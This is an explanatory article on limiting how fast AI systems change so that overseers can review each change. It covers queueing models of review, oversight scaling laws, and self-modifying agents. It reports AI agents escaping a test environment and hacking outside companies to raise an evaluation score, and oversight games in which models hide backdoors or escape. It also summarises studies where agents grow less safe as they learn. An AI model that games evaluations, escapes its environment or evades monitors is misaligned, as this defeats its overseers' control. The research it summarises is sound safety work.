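# Limiting How Fast AI Systems Can Change as a Safety Measure

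## What changes in an AI system, and what it means to limit the speed

Developers change AI systems all the time. They retrain them, rewrite the instructions they run on, and replace them with new models every few months. Some systems now edit parts of themselves. A *rate limit* is a proposed safety measure that restricts how much a system may change in a given time. It is meant to give *overseers* time to examine each change. The overseers are the people who must understand and approve changes, along with any tools or AI models they rely on. If a system changes faster than its overseers can examine it, they may approve versions they do not understand or find problems only after the system is in use.

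### How developers build and run a model

Most of these systems run on large language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. In *pretraining*, developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. They repeat this step an enormous number of times. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

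Nobody can read an edit to billions of weights line by line, as a programmer can with ordinary software, so overseers mostly have to test the new version and work out from its behaviour what has changed.

After pretraining, developers adjust the model through further training, called *fine-tuning*. One common form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Gains in capability increasingly come from these later stages, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review. Throughout training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at a given point, so they can compare versions or go back to an earlier one.

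A finished model can answer a single question or work as an *agent*. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop: it takes in the state of its surroundings (a file, the output of a tool), chooses an action, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The *harness* is their term for everything around the model that makes this possible. It includes the standing instructions, the tools the agent can call and its stores of memory. Both people and the agent can inspect and edit all of it.

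Before selling new models, companies also use them internally, including for AI research. This is called *internal deployment*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company could automate much of its research this way without anyone outside noticing.

### Where the changes happen

Change can enter a system in five places. The frequencies below are rough, and they differ between companies.

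| What changes | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The research staff who run the training | Continuously during a training run; the longest runs last three months or more |
| Instructions and tools | Engineers, business customers, or the agent itself | From every few weeks to many times in a day |
| Memory | Usually the agent, as it works | After any task, or in the middle of one |
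| Released version (the model that customers actually reach) | Company management | Every few weeks to every few months |
| Sequence of generations (each new model replacing the last) | Company leadership, which commits the computing power | Every several months |

Most commercial models do not learn from their users after release. A startup that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes on his website describes them as "trained once and then frozen". The startup wants to change that, and some researchers already update weights during use. How long a change lasts depends on which part of the system is changed. According to Chen and colleagues, a model that revises an answer before giving it is not changed afterward, a weight update made during use lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. An edit to an agent's instructions can still be in effect months later, beneath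 hundreds of other edits, even though it may look trivial next to a training run.

Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who checks each change. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic test approves changes while people audit the results and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, approves and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed relies on automatic tests with people auditing. But the survey can only cover what companies publish, and they probably publish least about their most advanced practice. On the largest decisions, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still determine whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

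New models replace old ones quickly. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that at the current pace new models would raise the stakes significantly "every couple of weeks". His comment was published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies.

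### Frequency, step size and drift

How fast a system is changing depends on how often changes come (frequency) and how much each one alters the system (*step size*). Overseers also need to know the *cumulative drift*: how far the system has moved from the last version they fully reviewed. Call that version $v_0$, and suppose the system has since gone through $n$ changes to reach $v_n$. Given some measure of distance $d$, the size of step $i$ is $d(v_{i-1}, v_i)$, the drift is $d(v_0, v_n)$, and

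$$d(v_0, v_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(v_{i-1}, v_i).$$

Drift comes close to the sum of the steps when the changes all push the same way, and stays small when they cancel out.

Suppose a rule lets an agent rewrite at most 1% of its instructions in one edit. An agent that makes twenty such edits a day could still replace the whole text in five days, and every edit would pass a check that compared it only with the previous version. Limiting the size of each change therefore does little unless there is also a limit on how often changes can be made, or a full review once the total change from the original passes a set amount.

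Choosing $d$, the measure of change, is difficult. A one-line edit that gives an agent access to the internet changes very little text but has large consequences. A long training run may change millions of weights and barely affect behaviour. Scores on capability tests are easier to interpret, but a model could keep the same score while becoming less honest. Any rate limit has to use some measure, and it won't limit changes that the measure misses.

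### Rate limits, ceilings, pauses and shutdowns

Public discussion often conflates several different measures. A *capability ceiling* limits how capable a system may become, however slowly it gets there. A rate limit restricts only how fast capability may increase, without setting a final level. A *pause* temporarily stops a specified kind of work. An *emergency shutdown* immediately switches a system off in response to a problem that has already begun.

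Chan and colleagues list conditions that governments might attach to continued development, including rate limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, includes a ceiling that would bar companies from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. The group preferred a version in which the permitted level moves, so that companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. A ceiling that rises on a schedule is in effect a rate limit, so the two kinds of rule are less distinct than they seem.

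The same proposals include a pause, during which the government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training as an emergency measure, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A rate limit would have applied before that discovery, when nothing seemed wrong.

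*Pacing* is a broader term, which the AI Futures Project uses to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level comes into being. Any of the measures above, except perhaps the shutdown, could serve that end. But pacing does not always limit the rate of change. A company could hold back a model for a year and then make one enormous leap, which would delay the date but leave overseers with a bigger step to review than before. The AI Futures Project worries about a similar problem internationally, where computing power left unused during an agreement could drive a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed.

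### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the current interest in speed comes from *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. People use the term differently. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says Anthropic had not reached that point. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Favaro and Clark meant full autonomy and Amodei meant progress toward it.

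The spectrum starts with routine coding help. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code unaided until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which models build and train their successors, has no date. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an openly published mathematics model, divides the same spectrum into five levels. At level four, an AI system plans and carries out research within objectives that people set, and at level five it also picks the objectives. The contributors' ratings ran from two to four depending on the task, with more room for autonomy in operational work than in design, so a single grade for a whole company would hide the differences between tasks.

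By the companies' own figures, their AI research is partly automated and becoming more so. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. FutureSearch (2026) noted in October that Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon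 model listed the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

None of this settles whether the process is self-reinforcing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI makes the assistance better, and that the process can keep itself going without people. Evidence for the first does not prove the third. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the question as a number, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When $\mathcal{R}_{AI} > 1$, a gain in one development cycle produces a larger gain in the next. The value depends on the whole research operation, not on how intelligent a model is, so no capability test could measure it directly.

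Chan and colleagues use a related quantity, the returns to research effort, $r$, which describes whether, after full automation, the growing workforce of AI researchers outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if $r > 1$ and fades if $r < 1$. Estimates from past data in three subfields of AI centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are highly uncertain, because the data are thin and shortages of computing power or long training runs could hold progress back. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains from automation so far have not reached the level that would trigger such an acceleration. But a review process built for yearly or quarterly steps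 could not keep up with that pace, and the possibility is enough to make people want ways of slowing progress ready beforehand.

### How the idea reached public debate in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. In 2026 the companies building the models began to ask for some way to slow down.

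In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, Favaro and Clark reported that the typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. They said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and said a pause by one company alone would achieve much less. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging a global pause, which is stronger than its call for the option to pause.

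On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. One early version carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) soon counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not specify a speed.

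Amodei's essay followed on September 12 and went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the acceleration he had seen since roughly that summer and the Hugging Face incident. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", unlike people who want development to stop altogether.

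The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which listed speed limits on self-improvement separately from pacing the frontier.

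## How review capacity sets a safe speed

*Review capacity* is the amount of change that overseers can examine properly in a given time. If changes arrive faster than that, overseers must either let a backlog build up or read less carefully and skip some changes. A rate limit set below review capacity lets them examine every change properly without falling behind.

Until recently, making changes was slow enough that reviewers could keep up without any rule limiting speed. In a comment that the blogger thezvi reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond says that "human frictions" used to put a buffer between model releases, which gave researchers time to probe the new model and design better tests. Ordinary software had a similar buffer. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own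 code*, that managers used to screen ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he said, "review is the only gate left". Gill sells review tools, so he has an interest in this being true, but Hammond does not, and he describes much the same thing happening with AI models.

### A queue of changes

Suppose that changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a week, and that one team reviews them one at a time at an average rate of $\mu$ a week, with some reviews taking longer than others. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), the mean time between a change arriving and the team clearing it is

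$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}, \qquad \lambda < \mu.$$

If a team can review ten changes a week and eight arrive, the average change takes half a week to clear. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks, and the average number of changes in the queue rises from four to nineteen. If eleven arrive, the backlog keeps growing by about one change a week.

Increasing the rate from 8 to 9.5 changes a week, a rise of only 19%, quadruples the wait. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the team can clear the resulting backlog only with its spare capacity. At 9.5 changes a week, that capacity is just half a review a week. The safe speed is therefore some way below review capacity, and a limit set equal to that capacity would be too loose.

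The queue model assumes that changes wait their turn. A company in a hurry may put them into use anyway. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models what happens then. If the team reads as many changes as it can and lets the rest through, the share it reads is $\rho = \min(1, \mu/\lambda)$. Let $f$ be the fraction of changes with a certain kind of flaw and $d$ the chance that a reviewer who reads a flawed change catches it. The number of flawed changes that get through each week is

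$$E = \lambda f (1 - \rho d).$$

Gholinejad considers changes that are flawed because they rely on out-of-date information about a project, such as a decision that someone has since reversed. In his illustrative numbers, each change relies on five pieces of information, and each piece has a 5% chance of being out of date, so about 23% of changes rest on at least one stale fact. Reviewers catch 80% of the flawed changes they read. If a team can read ten changes a week, about 0.45 flawed changes get through when ten arrive, 2.7 when twenty arrive and 7.2 when forty arrive. Four times as many changes let through sixteen times as many flawed ones, because nobody reads any change beyond the tenth. These numbers are assumptions, and some stale facts do no harm, but the jump doesn't depend on the exact values. Gholinejad notes that a team can avoid it by limiting its AI agents to the number of changes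 its reviewers can read, though it then gives up some of what the agents could do.

Real review probably misses more than either model predicts. Both models assume that reviewers are equally careful whatever their workload. If people skim when the queue is long, $d$ falls, and escapes rise before the team reaches its nominal capacity. Both models also assume that changes are independent. One edit might let an agent install software and another might give it internet access, and a reviewer could reasonably approve each without noticing what they allow together. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and twenty form 190.

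More reviewing time doesn't always help. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish reviewers who slip up from reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a given kind of failure. A second look can fix only the slips. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's edits to complex software as it makes them, since even the software's developers often don't know what a change will affect. They also warn about systems in which a person must approve each action but has no real opportunity to judge it. Such a system could clear its review queue quickly while giving almost no protection.

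A slow pace also doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking the changes. According to thezvi, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's training runs went unnoticed for months in 2026 and came to light only after the company's models hacked Hugging Face.

### Fewer changes or smaller ones

A company could obey a limit on the number of changes by making each one bigger. If it makes half as many changes but each is twice as large, the system changes just as much over a month, and the overseers may be worse off.

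The team in the earlier example can review ten changes a week and receives eight. If the company combines those eight in pairs, four double-sized changes arrive each week. If each takes exactly twice as long to review, the team can handle five a week, and the average wait rises from half a week to a full week. If each takes two and a half times as long, the team can handle only four, which leaves no spare capacity, so the queue keeps growing even though the company has halved the number of changes.

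Whether large changes take disproportionately long depends on what reviewers have to do. Suppose that the effort of reviewing a change of size $s$ grows as $s^a$. A total amount of change $T$, divided into equal steps, then takes effort proportional to

$$\frac{T}{s} \times s^a = T s^{a-1}.$$

When $a > 1$, small steps take less effort overall. This is likely for code, because the parts of a large edit can interact and because the cause of a failed test is harder to find when many things have changed at once. Software engineers generally prefer small, frequent changes for these reasons. When $a < 1$, large steps take less effort overall. This can happen with whole models, since a full set of safety tests takes roughly the same effort however little the model has changed. A company that ran the full set after every small adjustment would use most of its review capacity repeating tests.

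The best step size is probably different for an agent's instructions than for a new generation of models. In either case, a rule could limit both the total change each month and the size of each step.

### How far a new model can be ahead of its overseers

With a new generation of models, capability matters as well as the amount of change. A model much more capable than whoever checks it may be able to hide things from them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

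They had fourteen language models play games against each other in two roles. A *Houdini* tries to get away with something, and a *Guard* tries to stop it. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn the difference between two players into a probability that one beats the other. For a Guard rated $E_G$ and a Houdini rated $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

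$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Researchers measured each model's general capability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. On the Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general capability, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

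| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, through discussion and voting, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

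These odds are poor, and the 51.7% for Debate is barely better than a coin toss. They are also optimistic in one respect, because they apply only if overseers cross the gap in the number of steps that works best.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were also instructed to deceive, and a model with its own reasons for deception may behave differently. The models tested date from early 2025 or before and are well behind those in use now.

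The games also differed in which side gained more from extra capability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more, mainly because stronger ones more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis. This is mildly encouraging for code review, though real attacks can spread across many files and the backdoors in this game did not.

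Engels and colleagues then asked whether overseers could cross a large gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. In the simplest version of their model, skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability. Write $\Delta$ for the whole gap, $n$ for the number of stages, and $L$ for the Guard's lead, in points, over a Houdini of equal general capability. The chance that every stage succeeds is

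$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - L)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the Guard's lead is also 800, so the Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 99% of the time. Crossing the gap in one stage succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages raise this to 83% and five to 88%, but twenty lower it to 78% because every stage is another chance to fail. If the Guard has no lead, a single stage succeeds about 1% of the time, and adding stages slightly lowers that rate.

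This supports smaller steps between model generations only if overseers have a method of checking that favours them over an equally capable opponent, and only if they finish checking each model before they rely on it to check the next. A company that trains several intermediate models but skips the checks between them gets none of the benefit.

Frequency comes back in when failures are permanent. Engels and colleagues suppose that a new round of oversight takes place every $\tau$ months and fails with probability $p_f$, and that one failure means losing control for good. The time after which the chance of still being in control drops to one half is

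$$t_{1/2} = \tau \, \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p_f)}.$$

With a 5% chance of failure per round, this half-life is about 13.5 rounds, which is nearly seven years if rounds come every six months and just over one year if they come monthly. Switching from six-month to yearly rounds would double the half-life in years if the risk per round stayed at 5%. But if the larger step raised the risk to 10%, the half-life would be about 6.6 years, slightly shorter than before. A slower schedule of larger steps could therefore bring no safety benefit. Nobody knows the real value of $p_f$, and it is unlikely to stay constant from one generation to the next, so the formula is more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting when a failure will happen.

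### How scarce review already is

AI has made writing code much faster than checking it. According to Google figures reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share of the company's new code that AI generates and human developers then review rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026. Because these figures are shares, they don't show how much code each reviewer has to read.

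In October 2026, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People can do either without reviewing a change well, but most changes still had to wait for someone's attention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with people still involved even where AI has taken over some components. This fits the idea that human attention limits the overall pace, although shortages of computing power could produce the same result.

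Kerner describes a survey by the publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that each developer had been submitting at least 25% more *pull requests* (bundles of code changes sent for review) since adopting AI tools. In the example above, a 25% increase would take the team from eight changes a week to ten, using up all of its spare capacity. The pull requests were also getting bigger, so reviewers had both more changes and larger ones to check. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

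The survey also suggests that review is getting shallower. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and people's impressions of a bottleneck are weaker evidence than records of how long reviews take. Still, Anthropic also reported that human review had become a bottleneck in its own engineering by mid-2026.

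According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The number of rounds doesn't show how thorough the review was or whether any person understood the result. The AI reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

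Research has a similar problem. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a high in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. The company's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI tools, but someone has to interpret the additional experiments whatever caused them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science and asks how to keep peer review "afloat" as AI agents generate more ideas.

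### AI reviewers

An obvious objection is that AI can review changes as well as produce them. Review capacity might then rise along with the number of changes, and a limit based on how fast people read would make little sense.

In the example with forty changes a week, human reviewers read a quarter of them and catch 80% of the flawed ones they read, so 80% of all flawed changes get through. An AI reviewer that caught only 60% but read everything would cut that to 40%. A less accurate reviewer can therefore catch more flaws overall if it has time to read every change. Even so, about 3.6 flawed changes would get through each week, eight times as many as when the team received ten changes and people read them all. AI review raises the safe speed in this example, but not enough to keep up with a fourfold increase in changes.

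AI reviewers look strongest where someone can score the result automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from an Anthropic research programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, and their best methods substantially reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Safety research differs from reviewing someone else's changes, but the result suggests that AI can do much of the work of finding and fixing problems that people already know how to measure.

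Many judgments overseers make have no such score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used a model to write the proposals, then asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept only the 92 comparisons on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's result is hard to distinguish from chance.

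Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. But newer models have not improved so far. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

People also found the task hard. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only about 53% of comparisons. Discussing the comparisons and dropping the less confident ratings raised this to 68%, and keeping only the clearest differences in score raised it to 77%. Good human judgment on questions like these seems to need several people and time to argue, so this kind of review is the hardest to speed up. The benchmark also leaves out the closest comparisons, where overseers would probably most want help.

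AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the models they review. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. An agent that missed a problem while writing the code is probably more likely than an independent reviewer to miss it again. Using a different company's model might help, though models trained on similar data could still share blind spots. Whenever a company replaces its reviewing model, someone has to check the new one. If the company does this every few weeks, the checking uses up part of the capacity the AI reviewer was supposed to add.

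Gholinejad proposes automatic checks on every change, with people approving the short list of decisions and rules that the checks enforce. He has built a system along these lines but reports no measurements of how well it works. There are far fewer decisions than changes, so people could keep up for longer. But a change that agrees with an out-of-date rule would pass. In a sample of 452 popular software projects on GitHub, Gholinejad found that nearly half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that listed locations within the project, somewhere between 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed.

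If AI takes over the checks that are easy to score, the remaining checks will determine how quickly a model can be reviewed. OpenAI expects this in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. A company might then test a new model's coding ability in an afternoon but still need weeks to decide whether it is honest, and a speed limit based on the coding test would be far too high.

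## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools and memory

An agent can change a lot while its weights stay the same, because much of the text its model receives comes from files in its harness. If the agent can edit those files, what it writes after one task affects how it handles the next.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. After a task, the agent reviews what happened and any feedback it received, and writes down what it learned. It then turns some of these notes into lasting changes. It can edit its instruction files, which the model sees on every task. It can write *skills*, which are saved procedures or code that it reuses on similar tasks. It can also store memories of earlier work and later retrieve the few that seem relevant.

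This kind of learning needs no training run, and it works with commercial models whose weights the user can't change. But it lets a system change without anyone releasing a new version, so nothing prompts overseers to look at it again. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act doesn't account for such changes. Its rules tacitly rely on a system's risks staying fairly stable over time, which is a poor assumption for an agent that adapts as it works.

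### How agents become less safe as they learn

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how an agent's safety changes as it improves itself. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, even though the summaries came from ordinary programming work.

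They found a similar drop after changing an agent's *workflow*, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. A program spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that scored best on coding problems. The best one it found had the model write three answers and then combined them. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which may also be the most damaging one when the request is harmful, even though nothing about the workflow looks dangerous.

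| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For memory, the agent received a reminder to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, the combining step received a reminder to pay attention to safety. Both reminders helped, but neither came close to restoring the original behaviour.

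The tool results have no "before" figure because the agents began without any tools. Shao and colleagues gave each agent 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of those cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular public projects, the most careful model rejected only 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that to 69.0%.

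In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. To test whether long prompts were distracting the models from their safety training, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a set of harmful web-browsing requests, GPT-4o complied with 37% before it had any memories, 51% with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because memories of successful work describe how to get things done and almost never when to stop.

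Das and colleagues tested newer models in a more realistic setting, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They let each agent learn from a series of ordinary tasks, then switched the learning off and compared the agent with a frozen copy that had learned nothing. The agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. They also had safety failures on 316 of 720 tests, while the frozen copies had none.

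That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the frozen copy would pass and the agent that had learned would fail. Across all the tests they tried in that search, the agents that had learned failed 32% of the time and the frozen copies 24%. That gap is smaller but still much too large to be chance. The best of the three models, GPT 5.6 Luna, failed 30% of the selected tests and the worst, Kimi K2.5, failed 61%, so a better model may reduce the problem without removing it.

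Most standard safety tests would miss these failures because they check how an agent responds to a harmful request. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists only a few benchmarks, all recent, that follow a stored change through to a later violation.

### Testing an edit before keeping it

The obvious remedy is to let the agent propose changes but have something else decide which ones last. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for an agent's written rules.

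1. Monitoring software scores the agent's work after every turn. If the score stays low for ten steps without improving, or falls well below its earlier peak, the software posts a notice.
2. The agent reads the notice, looks at what went wrong and writes a candidate rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action."
3. The software reruns up to three old sessions in which the failure occurred, this time with the new rule in place. It also reruns up to two *protected* cases, which are sessions where the agent did well on at least some measures.
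4. It compares the new scores with those on record, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule must raise the score it was meant to fix by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions, and no score may fall by 0.05 or more in any session.
5. A rule that passes stays in force for future sessions, and the software logs the evidence that justified keeping it. A rule that fails is dropped.
6. The software also retests the full set of active rules against all the stored cases, in case rules that are fine separately do harm together.

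People choose the tests and thresholds but don't approve individual rules. The agent can't edit the scoring software, the stored cases or the log. The rules are plain text outside the model, so anyone can read them and remove one later.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the system, which gave 16 comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. Among the rules it judged by rerunning old sessions, it kept 420 and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have kept all 211. About a third of the rules that fixed their target therefore did detectable damage elsewhere, and the true share could be higher because each test looked at no more than two protected cases.

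The system improved the agent's work modestly. The agent's average score was higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was clearly larger than chance in only two. In the largest comparison, on 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every proposed rule without testing it, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the testing.

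Rerunning the command-line tasks to test a rule would have meant rebuilding the whole environment. The system instead monitored the next three sessions and kept the rule if the failure became less frequent. This weaker test had no protected cases, and the system rejected no rules in those four runs.

Rules that had each passed could also do harm together. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from performing slightly better than its unmodified twin to slightly worse. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to attend to. The retest of all active rules missed the decline because it checked for large drops on individual stored cases, and this was a small drop spread over many new ones. Tayebati and colleagues tracked this over time in four other runs and found mixed results, so decline isn't inevitable,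 but capping the number of active rules would be an easy precaution.

### When a large improvement needs a person

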